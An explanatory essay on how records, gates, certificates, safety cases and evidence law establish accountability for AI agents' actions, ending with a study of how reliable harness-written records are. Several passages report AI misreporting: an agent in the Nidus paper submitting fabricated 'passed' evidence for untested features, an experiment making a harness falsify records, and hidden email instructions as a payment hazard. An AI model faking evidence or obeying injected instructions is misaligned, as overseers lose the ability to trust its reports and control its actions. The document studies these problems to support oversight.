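Companies can reduce the problem by keeping the facts in the signed receipt and the legal mapping in a separate, dated document. Gomes Marques partly does this. A company sends a regulator an "Audit Pack" containing the receipts, timestamps, public keys and policy files, along with a document stating which receipts the company offers as evidence under which law. The company can revise that document without changing the receipts. It can't revise the optional labels inside the receipts this way, and it would lose little by leaving them out.

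If two laws impose contradictory requirements on a receipt, Gomes Marques tells the software to refuse to issue it and to record the refusal in another receipt. This avoids issuing a receipt that breaks one of the laws, but leaves investigators with less information about an action that both laws cover. Recording the facts that both laws permit and noting the conflict seems more useful.

### Making a regulator's work cheaper

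Supporters of mapped records can accept all these limits and still argue that the mapping saves inspectors time. An inspector who receives an Audit Pack can search for every denied action, every policy change or every receipt with a given risk label. With an ordinary log, someone would first have to work out what the company's field names mean and which events matter.

Gomes Marques makes the argument most concretely for disputes between two companies' agents. Suppose the retailer's agent sends a payment instruction to the bank's agent through a payment platform, and an attacker who controls the platform changes the account number. Each company signs what its own agent sent or received, so both chains verify. To find the change, an investigator would have to obtain both sets of records and match them action by action. Under the profile, the bank's receipt can include a digest of the retailer's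 signed receipt, computed from the exact bytes that reached the bank. The investigator then only has to recompute that digest from the retailer's copy, if the retailer still has it. A mismatch shows that the two companies had different receipts.

Gomes Marques gives no figures for the time or money saved. Finding and comparing records would probably take less of both, especially if many companies use the same format. The savings would be smaller for the legal questions, because an inspector who searches by risk label finds only the actions the company chose to label. To learn whether the hiring agent treated older applicants unfairly, the inspector would still have to read a sample of the unlabelled receipts and the applications behind them.

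## The view that a record should decide whether an agent may act or publish

An inspector reading a company's receipts can find a double payment or an unfair ranking only after the money has gone or the applicant has lost the job. Some designers therefore want software to check the record before the agent acts, and to block the action if anything required is missing. The invoice record names an approver but has no settled delivery date and no evidence for the supplier's bank account, so software that required all three would have blocked the €18,000 payment.

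### The case for checking the record first

The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer to a fraudster, and nobody can recall a leaked customer list. A perfect record of either would help people assign blame and claim compensation, but only after the harm was done. A gate also gives developers a reason to keep good records. Developers can put off fixing a missing approver's name if it matters only in an audit next year, but they will probably fix it that day if it stops every payment.

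*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which software outside the model must write the evidence for an action to an append-only store before the action runs. The evidence includes the action, the permitted scope, the policy version and the decision. According to the paper, every executed action must therefore have evidence. This is true only of actions that pass through that software, and an entry written before an action runs cannot include its outcome.

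A gate also needs evidence that software can check. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) separates hard evidence, such as a test that the harness reruns, from soft evidence, which is only as reliable as what the model wrote. The invoice agent's statement that the account belongs to the supplier is soft evidence, while a match with the account number in the retailer's supplier register would be hard evidence.

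*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate of this kind and tests it with parts removed. The gate compares each proposed action with a company's rules and returns "allow", "review" or "deny". A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the full system never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the check for required evidence, it wrongly allowed 28.7 percent of cases. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same evidence rules that the system enforces, so removing the check was bound to cause errors. The result doesn't show how often real agents act without proper evidence.

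### Proof-Carrying Agent Actions

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for each important action that works across different companies' agent software. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program carries a proof that a machine can check. Wang's certificates contain records and digests, and do not prove mathematically that an action is safe.

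A certificate has five parts: a description of the action and its context, receipts from the software running the agent, receipts for human approvals, the material needed to replay the decision, and digests or attestations that reveal later changes. The governing software builds it in five steps:

1. Check the proposed action against policy before it has any effect.
2. Open a record for the action.
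3. Record what the agent assumed.
4. Wait for a person's approval, if policy requires it.
5. Record the outcome and close the certificate.

For the invoice, step 3 would record the assumption about the bank account while there was still time to question it. Blocked actions also get certificates.

The same action can take several forms. An agent might publish a file with a typed command in one system and a tool call in another. *CAVA* (2026), a companion design, converts both into a standard description and computes a fingerprint from it before anyone approves the action.

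In Wang's reference implementation, OSuite, the governing software makes the final decision on approvals and closes the certificate, while the system running the agent carries out the action. OSuite cannot always stop that system. When it receives evidence only after the action, it labels the approval `observe_only`, and the certificate is then an ordinary after-the-fact record.

Wang tested OSuite on 24 scenarios, each replayed on four kinds of agent system, for 96 runs. Depending on the scenario, the correct response was to allow the action, simulate it first, ask a person or block it. OSuite chose correctly every time, compared with 58.3 percent for a set of fixed rules and 37.5 percent for a single risk score. The fixed rules caught every severe case, but only 40 percent of the actions they blocked should have been blocked.

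Accuracy fell to 87.5 percent when Wang removed information about where an action's effects would go and whose account it used. Removing the integrity protections left accuracy at 100 percent, although the stored records no longer passed the test for unexplained changes.

Wang, who works for Ond Holdings, withheld the scenarios and the exact policy thresholds, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how hard it was. The agent systems supplied only 51.6% of the expected receipts, because some of them report little or nothing until an action is over. Wang acknowledges that a perfect score on this benchmark does not mean the problem is solved.

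### A claim edited after approval

Publishing is also an action, and someone can easily change a text between its approval and its release. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a motivating case in which a person approves version c₁ of a claim and an editor then changes it to c₂.

Suppose the retailer's agent drafts this sentence for the company website: "Nine in ten of our chairs survived a test simulating ten years of use." The record contains the laboratory's report, the analysis that produced the figure and the marketing manager's signed approval. An editor shortens the sentence to "Nine in ten of our chairs last ten years", and the web page leaves out a note that the laboratory tested only one model of chair.

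The report, the analysis and the signature are all genuine, so someone who checked each one separately would find nothing wrong. But all three refer to c₁, and customers read c₂. Tiltack and colleagues call this "silent epistemic promotion", meaning that the published claim looks better supported than its records justify.

Their protocol identifies each version by a digest of its exact wording together with its evidence, analyses and policy. Software then makes six checks, which they call obligations:

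| Obligation | What it requires | What could fail for the chair claim |
|---|---|---|
| E1, evidence | Authenticated sources linked to this version | The laboratory report is linked only to c₁ |
| R1, analyses | Each required analysis names its target and output, or the record states that it did not run | The analysis names c₁ |
| M1, measurement | The record states whether anyone measured the quantity, with support for that statement | The record doesn't state whether anyone measured ten years of real use |
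| A1, authorization | An authorised person approved this exact version | The manager approved c₁ |
| S1, presentation | The published page matches the record, including its limitations | The note about one model is missing |
| L1, history | Publication and later challenges, corrections and withdrawals stay in order | A correction is missing from the history |

Each check has one of three results. `PASS` comes with a witness, which is evidence that this version met the requirement. `FAIL` comes with a counterexample that shows where the version broke the requirement. `CANNOT_VERIFY` means the check could not determine whether the version met the requirement. A second test confirms that each result belongs to this version and is recent enough to use.

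All six obligations must pass, and there is no overall score, so excellent laboratory evidence cannot make up for an outdated approval. A statement that nobody measured something can pass M1 if the record supports it, because M1 tests disclosure.

After the edit that produced c₂, the manager's signature remains a true record of a decision about c₁. If the software can establish that the edit changed the meaning, A1 fails because the approval is stale. If it cannot establish how the versions are related, A1 returns `CANNOT_VERIFY`. If someone relabels the old approval as an approval of c₂, the relabelled approval no longer matches what the manager signed. In all three cases the software blocks publication, and the retailer must get a new approval and run all six checks again.

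When all six pass, the software can issue a permit for that version, destination and period. Publishing uses up the permit. If the website crashes and the software tries again, it can recover the same publication record but cannot use the permit for a second publication. But the protocol does not guarantee that a version will only ever have one permit.

MewDesign, a software company that sells an AI design product, has reported a real case of the same problem with its coding agents (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Loop Engineering*). When a new edit arrived after someone had approved a code change, the workflow discarded the approval and blocked reuse of the old test results. Five proposed changes reached the stage where the workflow tied approval to an exact version, of which three went on to test releases and two stopped. This shows that a working business can use the rule, but Pang and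 colleagues had no comparison group and do not claim that it made the business safer or more productive.

### How far the publication protocol has been tested

Tiltack and colleagues tested their rules mainly by model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of a system can reach. Ten models had 110,764 distinct safe states in total, and none broke the rules. They also built 76 deliberately unsafe configurations, for example by letting an old approval carry over to a new version. Each produced the expected violation or, in a model of what different observers can see, the expected blind spot.

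These results apply only to the ten small models, which assume that the individual checks work correctly. Six of the models, with 80,376 of the states, came unchanged from an earlier version and do not test the newest rules about time. Those rules fix a fault in the previous version, which allowed publication with an authentication proof dated before the human decision it was supposed to confirm.

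In a later in-house test, different programs agreed with the expected result in all 183 scored cases. But the team had already changed the programs to work together, partly to match known outcomes. In one unscored case, every combination of programs passed a measurement whose requirements the specification had left unclear, so their agreement could not settle whether it should have passed.

Tiltack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently built and tested the protocol from its specification alone, and that they have no field study of publishers or readers and no data on how often stale approvals cause problems in publishing. Outside tests would be especially valuable because Tiltack coordinates projects that use the wider system and expects to join a company whose engineers are implementing it.

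### What passing a gate shows

In these systems, a "certificate", "permit" or "publication authority" means that software found that an action met a list of conditions, usually one that the company running the agent chose. The words suggest that a competent body has examined the action. Wang's system also produces "buyer assurance" documents, which makes the confusion more likely. Tiltack and colleagues state that their permit carries no legal or editorial authority, and that the protocol offers no protection if an authorised person approves a false claim. If the marketing manager signs c₂ and the retailer's policy accepts the laboratory report as sufficient support, the misleading sentence can pass.

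An agent can also meet the conditions with false evidence. *Nidus* (2026), a paper on a system for AI-assisted engineering, describes an agent that submitted fabricated evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. When work can continue only if the record meets certain conditions, an agent trained to finish its tasks has a reason to enter whatever is required, true or not, much as Clifford expects compulsory citations to produce invented sources. Hard evidence from outside the agent reduces this danger, but some conditions require judgement, such as whether a source supports a claim.

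### Binding an approval to a wrong judgement

Tiltack and colleagues cite a study of such judgements by Alpay and Alpay (2026), *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*. It tested the checker that an AI product called Lightcap uses before releasing an answer. The test used 900 answers in which people had already marked any statement that the supplied sources did not support. Of these, 302 had at least one such statement and 598 had none.

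The checker asks a language model to assess several things, including whether an answer meets the request and uses its sources properly. With Ministral 14B, a fairly small model, it accepted 291 of the 302 unsupported answers. As a direct baseline, Alpay and Alpay asked the same model only whether the evidence supported every factual statement, and it accepted 41 of the unsupported answers.

| Method | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported share of accepted answers |
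|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcap's checker | 291 of 302 | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Direct baseline | 41 of 302 | 66.9% | 9.3% |
| Accept everything | 302 of 302 | 100% | 33.6% |

The last column is the most damaging for the checker, because publishing everything would have given readers almost the same proportion of unsupported answers. The baseline stopped far more of them but also rejected about a third of the good answers. The two methods differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. Stronger models might do much better. The labels record whether the supplied sources support an answer, not whether it is true.

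Lightcap binds each approval to a digest of the exact answer, so nobody can swap in a different text under the old approval. In a separate test, this protection worked for all 35 changed answers. But the binding doesn't prevent wrong approvals. If the checker accepts the unsupported sentence "Nine in ten of our chairs last ten years", the digest will still match and the approval will still be valid. A later reader can prove which sentence the checker approved, which helps in tracing the mistake.

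The binding also left out the evidence. Alpay and Alpay took 65 approved answers and changed only the recorded version of the evidence, as would happen if a source were corrected or withdrawn. All 65 still passed the publication check. An experimental version of the check that included the evidence in the binding rejected all 65. This supports Tiltack and colleagues' decision to tie evidence and approval to the same version, as long as someone makes a sound new judgement when the evidence changes.

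A new judgement may be worse than the old one. In another experiment, a larger model revised answers that the checker had already approved, and each revision the checker accepted replaced the original. The share of answers that didn't match the reference answers rose from 18.5 to 27.7 percent. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, and the sample was too small to establish that rechecking generally does harm. Still, how useful it is to require a new approval for every edit depends on how well the person or program giving it judges.

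### When a gate stops good work

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoopSkill* that a gate that rejects everything would never let a bad action through. They apply this point to their own strict system for coding agents, which accepts a step only if the task, the code, the report and the reviewer's decision all match. With 30 minutes for each task, the system produced a correct fix in 7 of 19 scored tasks, compared with 11 of 19 for an agent with a separate reviewer and 14 of 20 for an ordinary agent. None of the 19 strict runs reached the final acknowledgement, even when the code was right. The researchers stopped the study early after seeing initial results and call it exploratory, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a gate that no run gets through is not ready for use.

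VeriWeave Govern had a milder form of the problem. On 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law, two people working independently both judged that 80 actions could go ahead. The system allowed 50 of these and sent the other 30 to a person. It never allowed an action that the two people would have stopped, but neither did a language model with no such gate, which made only four errors in all. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues argue that an unnecessary review does less harm than an unauthorised action, which is reasonable for an €18,000 payment to an unconfirmed account. But for routine work, a manager who keeps receiving harmless requests may start approving them without reading, and the gate would accept those approvals too.

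## The view that people need a judgement of safety or legality, and a record is not enough

A gate can block a payment that breaks the retailer's rules, but the supplier and the bank can't tell from that whether the rules are any good. Certifiers, safety engineers and lawyers argue that most people who deal with an agent couldn't work this out from its record either. The supplier's bookkeeper can check an invoice but probably can't recompute a hash chain, and a job applicant whom the hiring agent rejected may not know that a record exists. For lifts, medicines and company accounts, people rely on a competent examiner who has stated a conclusion and stands to lose money or a licence if it was careless. If 500 companies buy the same accounts agent, one thorough examination can also save effort by replacing 500 poor ones.

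Even an expert needs more than a complete record to judge whether an agent is safe. Suppose the record shows that one payment in 5,000 went to the wrong account. Whether that is safe enough depends on how large the payments are, whether the bank can recover them and how often human clerks make the same mistake. Someone has to choose an acceptable error rate and justify it. Zhao points out that "our agent is safe" can't be checked against any record, because it names no policy, period, records or rule for deciding. Certifiers and safety engineers replace such sentences with claims that evidence can support or refute.

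### What a certificate needs

A certificate means little without a published standard, a stated scope, a body competent to judge and a way to withdraw the result. A provenance record has no equivalent of withdrawal. The record of a payment made in June still describes that payment whatever happens later, but a certifier who learns in July that the agent pays forged invoices can suspend its certificate and warn everyone who relies on it.

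The EU's AI Act sets up such a system for high-risk AI, though it often relies on the provider's own judgement. Under Article 40, providers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply. Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match that documentation. An outside "notified body" takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need one under other laws.

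Under Article 47, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and takes responsibility for the system's compliance. Article 48 then requires the CE mark, which can be digital if the product is software. A CE mark on a hiring agent will therefore usually rely on the vendor's own declaration, but a named company has still stated that the system meets the law, and authorities can fine it or order the product off the market if the statement is false. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Where a notified body has issued a certificate, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem.

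ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. An accredited certification body audits the organisation, normally issues a certificate for three years and returns each year for a further audit. The certificate covers the management system, not a product, so the vendor of the retailer's accounts agent could hold one while the agent had a serious fault. The auditor would check whether the vendor has a working process for finding and fixing such faults, and might sample the agent's records to see whether people follow it.

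AIUC-1, a scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to certifying the agent itself. Schellman (2026) became its first authorised auditor in February. Sensiba, another auditing firm, explains that certification starts with defining which product or agent to assess. The auditor then reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make it misbehave. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the process takes roughly four to ten weeks and the certificate lasts 12 months if technical tests take place at least every three months. Since June, certified companies have been able to show an AIUC-1 mark in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) public registry of cloud and AI providers.

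This offers much more than a record does, because somebody tries to make the agent fail. But AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas outside accreditation bodies oversee those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001. The vendor chooses its auditor and, since the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", has much of the say over what to submit. A vendor could submit an agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out the one that issues refunds. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* nonetheless promotes the certificate as helping to show that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in companies. Buyers should check the certificate's scope before relying on that claim, and ask what happens if the vendor changes the model the week after a test.

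### A safety claim concerns runs that have not happened yet

Safety engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with a claim, which for the accounts agent might be that over the next year no more than one payment in 10,000 will go to an account that doesn't belong to the payee. The engineer then lists the hazards, the ways this could go wrong, and addresses each one with an argument and evidence.

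| Hazard | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster sends an invoice with a changed account number | The payment software pays only accounts in the supplier register | Tests with forged invoices |
| An email contains hidden instructions to the agent | The agent has no means of changing the register | Access settings, and attempts by outside testers to get round them |
| The harness repeats a payment after a timeout | The bank's interface accepts each invoice number once | Tests that interrupt payments halfway |
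| An employee enters a fraudster's account in the register | A second employee phones the supplier on a known number first | Phone records and spot checks |

Most of this evidence comes from tests, settings and procedures, not from the agent's past work. Past runs also provide some evidence, but elementary probability limits how much.

Suppose the agent sends each payment to the wrong account with some unknown probability *p*, and the payments are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of no errors in *n* payments is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the error rate at which a clean history of that length would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

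```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
p ≈ 3/n        since ln(0.05) ≈ -3, and ln(1 - p) ≈ -p for small p
```

If the retailer makes 6,000 payments a year, clean histories of different lengths give these results:

| Payments without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Errors a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 177 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 18 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.6 |

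After 1,000 payments without an error, the retailer cannot rule out that its agent misdirects 18 a year. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the payment history alone cannot show that. To support a claim of one error in 10,000 from that history, the retailer would need about 30,000 payments, or five years' worth, without an error. A single error would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

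Real histories are usually weaker evidence than the formula implies. If the agent's errors depend on the layout of each supplier's invoices, and the 1,000 payments went to 20 suppliers, the retailer has closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000. The upper limit on the share of suppliers whose invoices cause errors is then about 14 percent. Errors can also go unnoticed. In the invoice record, nothing supported the agent's belief that the account belonged to the supplier, so a payment to a fraudster could have looked correct until the supplier complained. If the retailer notices only half of the agent's errors, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*.

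The formula also requires conditions to stay the same, and for agents they seldom do for long. Over five years the vendor will probably replace the model several times, and each replacement could change the error rate. Careful engineers would then restart the count or explain why the old runs still apply. Attackers are a harder problem because they don't send a random sample of invoices. Someone who finds an email that fools the agent will send more like it, and the retailer can learn little about how the agent will handle those emails from a history without attacks.

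Test scores need similar care. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, Zhao and colleagues' benchmark for methods that flag agents with more permissions than their tasks need. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A combination of five rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' scores on the separate sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On one source, a method that looked only at the order in which configurations declared their tools got a perfect score, because of how that data had been put together. Zhao concludes that none of these scores show that the rules would work in a new deployment. A safety engineer would have to argue for that separately, by showing that the retailer's agent resembles the ones in the test.

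### What an assurance engagement demands before a conclusion

Accountants have a general procedure for examining statements that aren't financial accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions figures. It is the International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The retailer might ask a firm to examine this statement: "A manager approved every payment above €10,000 that our accounts agent made in 2026."

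Before accepting the work, the practitioner must establish that the statement concerns something people can identify and measure consistently, and that somebody at the retailer takes responsibility for it. The criteria must also be suitable and available to the report's readers. Here they would have to define, for example, who counts as a manager and whether one approval can cover a batch of payments. The practitioner must also expect to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If the harness is the only source of information about approvals and the retailer keeps no bank or authorization records, a careful practitioner may decline the work.

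The practitioner must be independent of the retailer and competent in the subject. They must also decide which errors are material, meaning serious enough to affect the decisions of people who use the report. Three missing approvals among 4,000 payments might not be material to an insurer, unless all three payments went to the same employee's account.

The conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to say that, in their opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and report whether they noticed anything that suggests the statement is wrong. If the authorization server's log for June were missing, the practitioner might have to qualify the conclusion or refuse to give one, even if every surviving record were in order.

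To check claims about agents, Zhao borrows this procedure's rule that suitable criteria and obtainable evidence must come first. Zhao states that the resulting verdicts are not assurance opinions, because the method leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. A company that called such a verdict "assurance" would be claiming professional safeguards that the method lacks.

### Whether a court admits the record, and what it decides

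A lawyer in the €900 dispute would begin with the contract and the law that governs it. The contract may require the retailer to give notice of late delivery within a certain number of days. Under some laws, the retailer may have lost its right to the deduction by paying the full €18,000 without protest. The record can help show what the retailer knew and when it paid, but it can't establish whether the contract required notice or whether the retailer lost that right.

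Before a United States federal court considers a record as evidence, the party offering it normally has to authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has made this easier for electronic material. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a record came from a process or system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certification for data copied from a device or file, usually by comparing the digests of the copy and the original. The party must give the other side reasonable notice and a chance to inspect the material. Unless a challenge succeeds, the party need not bring a technician to court to authenticate it.

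The digests and signatures in a provenance record suit this procedure well. But the committee that wrote the two provisions explained that a certification establishes only authenticity. The other side can still object that the exhibit is irrelevant or that it contains hearsay, which is broadly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. Both delivery emails are statements by people, so a party using one to prove when the chairs arrived must deal with the hearsay rule separately.

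American rule-makers have struggled to separate authenticity from reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an item by describing a process and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which sounds like a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses the two. In October 2025, the reporter to the federal rules committee warned that repealing the rule could cause problems for simple machine-generated evidence.

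A proposed Rule 707 would deal with reliability directly. According to the draft in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, it would apply to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. The judge would then have to find that the evidence rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt. Rule 707 would probably not affect an agent's entry giving the time of a payment, because that is not an expert opinion, but it probably would affect an agent's conclusion that the chairs broke because of weak glue.

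The rule is not in force and won't be soon. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed it in May after public comment and recommended no action for the time being. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent the draft back in June for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. For now, federal judges must apply the existing rules to agents' conclusions.

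### The Post Office Horizon cases

The history of computer evidence in England and Wales is a warning against trusting computer records too readily. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence in a criminal trial had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer was working properly or any fault had not affected the document. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence from the Ministry of Justice, explains that Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been, in which case the party relying on the record must prove that it was. According to the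 Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the old rule repealed.

The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that faults could make Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch accounts remotely.

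The presumption could be rebutted, but a subpostmaster had to find evidence of a fault in a system whose technical records the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The Bentham's Gaze article *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* adds that the same presumption matters in payment disputes. Hash chains and outside timestamps might have exposed some of the remote changes, but they would not have helped with a fault that produced a false balance before anyone signed it. The signature could even have made the false balance more convincing to a jury.

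Politicians agree that the presumption is a problem but disagree on how to replace it. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed restoring section 69. The justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but objected that the amendment would also cover text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Her speeches appear in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. When the Lords returned to the subject in March, the government was working on a new process, which peers complained would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system that made it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and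 Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

The Ministry of Justice had suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely captures, such as emails. An agent's record contains both. The warehouse's email was captured, while software generated the agent's belief that the bank account belonged to the supplier. Under such a reform, a court might have to treat these two entries in the same signed file differently.

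The €900 dispute would be a civil case, and Mayer Brown notes that in civil proceedings no equivalent presumption replaced the old rule on computer evidence. The judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the record. A record that the retailer's own harness wrote and the retailer offers in its own favour would deserve less weight than one that matches the bank's record.

A record doesn't settle who is liable, even if everyone believes it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The retailer would probably be liable to the supplier for its agent's payments in the same way. It might then try to recover its loss from the software vendor, but success would depend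 on their contract, which may cap what the vendor has to pay.

### The reply from people who design records

Record designers can accept nearly all of this and point out that each of these judgements needs evidence. AIUC-1 auditors read logs, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists keeping them among the scheme's controls. A safety engineer using the 3/*n* limit has to know how many runs took place and which version of the model, tools and settings each one used. Otherwise nobody can tell whether 30,000 clean payments came from one agent or from six successive ones. The subpostmasters suffered partly because they could not get the evidence that would have cleared them, and a certificate for Horizon might only have made their position worse.

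Designers also have a good reason to keep the conclusions out of the record. Suppose the retailer's harness adds `"safe": true` to every payment and signs the file. The field might repeat a certifier's finding, a safety engineer's estimate or a programmer's default, so if the payment goes wrong, the supplier can't tell who is responsible for the claim. The field would also stay in the signed file after a certifier had withdrawn the certificate. As with legal mappings, the record can avoid both problems by referring to a separate document and giving its issuer, scope and date, so that a reader can look up whether the certificate is still valid.

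The case for expert judgement is weakest on cost. A certificate is worth paying for when thousands of companies use an agent, and an assurance report when it covers a year of large payments. Nobody will commission either to settle a €900 dispute. The supplier's bookkeeper and the retailer's finance manager will have to work it out from the invoice record and their own emails, perhaps with an hour of a lawyer's time.

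## Can a record be believed if the agent's own software wrote it?

According to the invoice record, the model received the warehouse's email in full and the finance manager approved the payment. The retailer's own harness wrote both entries. A valid signature shows the supplier that nobody has changed the entries since, but it can't show that they were true or complete when written. Dai and colleagues use the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record backed only by its writer's word. Their study, which appeared in September 2026 with further runs added in November, measures how much an outsider can learn from such records.

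### A valid seal on a false record

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that the team audited keeps a record that an outsider could check independently. The team also rated each framework's session record on a five-step scale, from no lasting record to a ledger kept by several parties. Fourteen frameworks were on the lowest step, which includes software that rewrites or deletes its own records in normal use. The other two were one step up, with an append-only log that has a single writer.

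Two people rechecked 33 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 26, just under the 80 percent the team had required in advance. None of the 33 verdicts concerned outside checking, but the second vendor's model also found no framework that qualified, so a large error seems unlikely.

The easiest improvement would be a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also covers the one before. Dai and colleagues added a chain to aider, an open-source coding harness, and then made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness computed each digest from whatever it had just written.

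Harnesses also lose information when nobody interferes with them. The team ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released. In 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains a setting it doesn't accept. The records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9 percent), almost all for these two reasons.

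A refused call has no effect on the outside world, so omitting it from the record would be harmless in many disputes. But an investigator who wants to know what an agent tried to do would never learn of the attempt. Across 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader who had only the record could not tell whether it was one of the 33.

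### What readers can tell from the record alone

Five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, for at most seven minutes a run. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software. These 140 primary runs used Claude Sonnet 5, and another 140 used DeepSeek V4. A third set of 84 runs used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

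AI models from three vendors then acted as examiners. Each read a record and two items the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run, and the final changes to the code. Each examiner had to name the fault, quote the passages it relied on and state whether someone had altered the record. Volunteers did some of the same work on samples. The table gives results for the primary runs.

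| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 | People, by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
| Quotations with support beyond the agent's own words | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not measured |
| The examiner's own estimate of that share | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not measured |
| Altered records called altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
| Unaltered records called altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

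The records were clearly useful. Examiners who saw only the final code named the fault in 17 percent of runs or fewer.

But the examiners overstated the corroborated share of their quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points. The study counts quotations from tool results as corroborated and quotations from the model's messages as the agent's own account. In one record, for example, a tool result confirmed that a test file had not changed, and the model's next message included the words "All checks pass". Only a quotation from the tool result would count as corroborated. Even this rule is generous, because the harness also records the tool results. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written, though there were just two such items to quote.

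To test whether readers notice tampering, the team altered each of 115 records once, by removing something, rewriting something (such as turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding something that never happened. The team refined the changes until a model that saw both copies side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time. A model from a second vendor picked it 61 percent of the time, so the changes were hard to detect but not undetectable.

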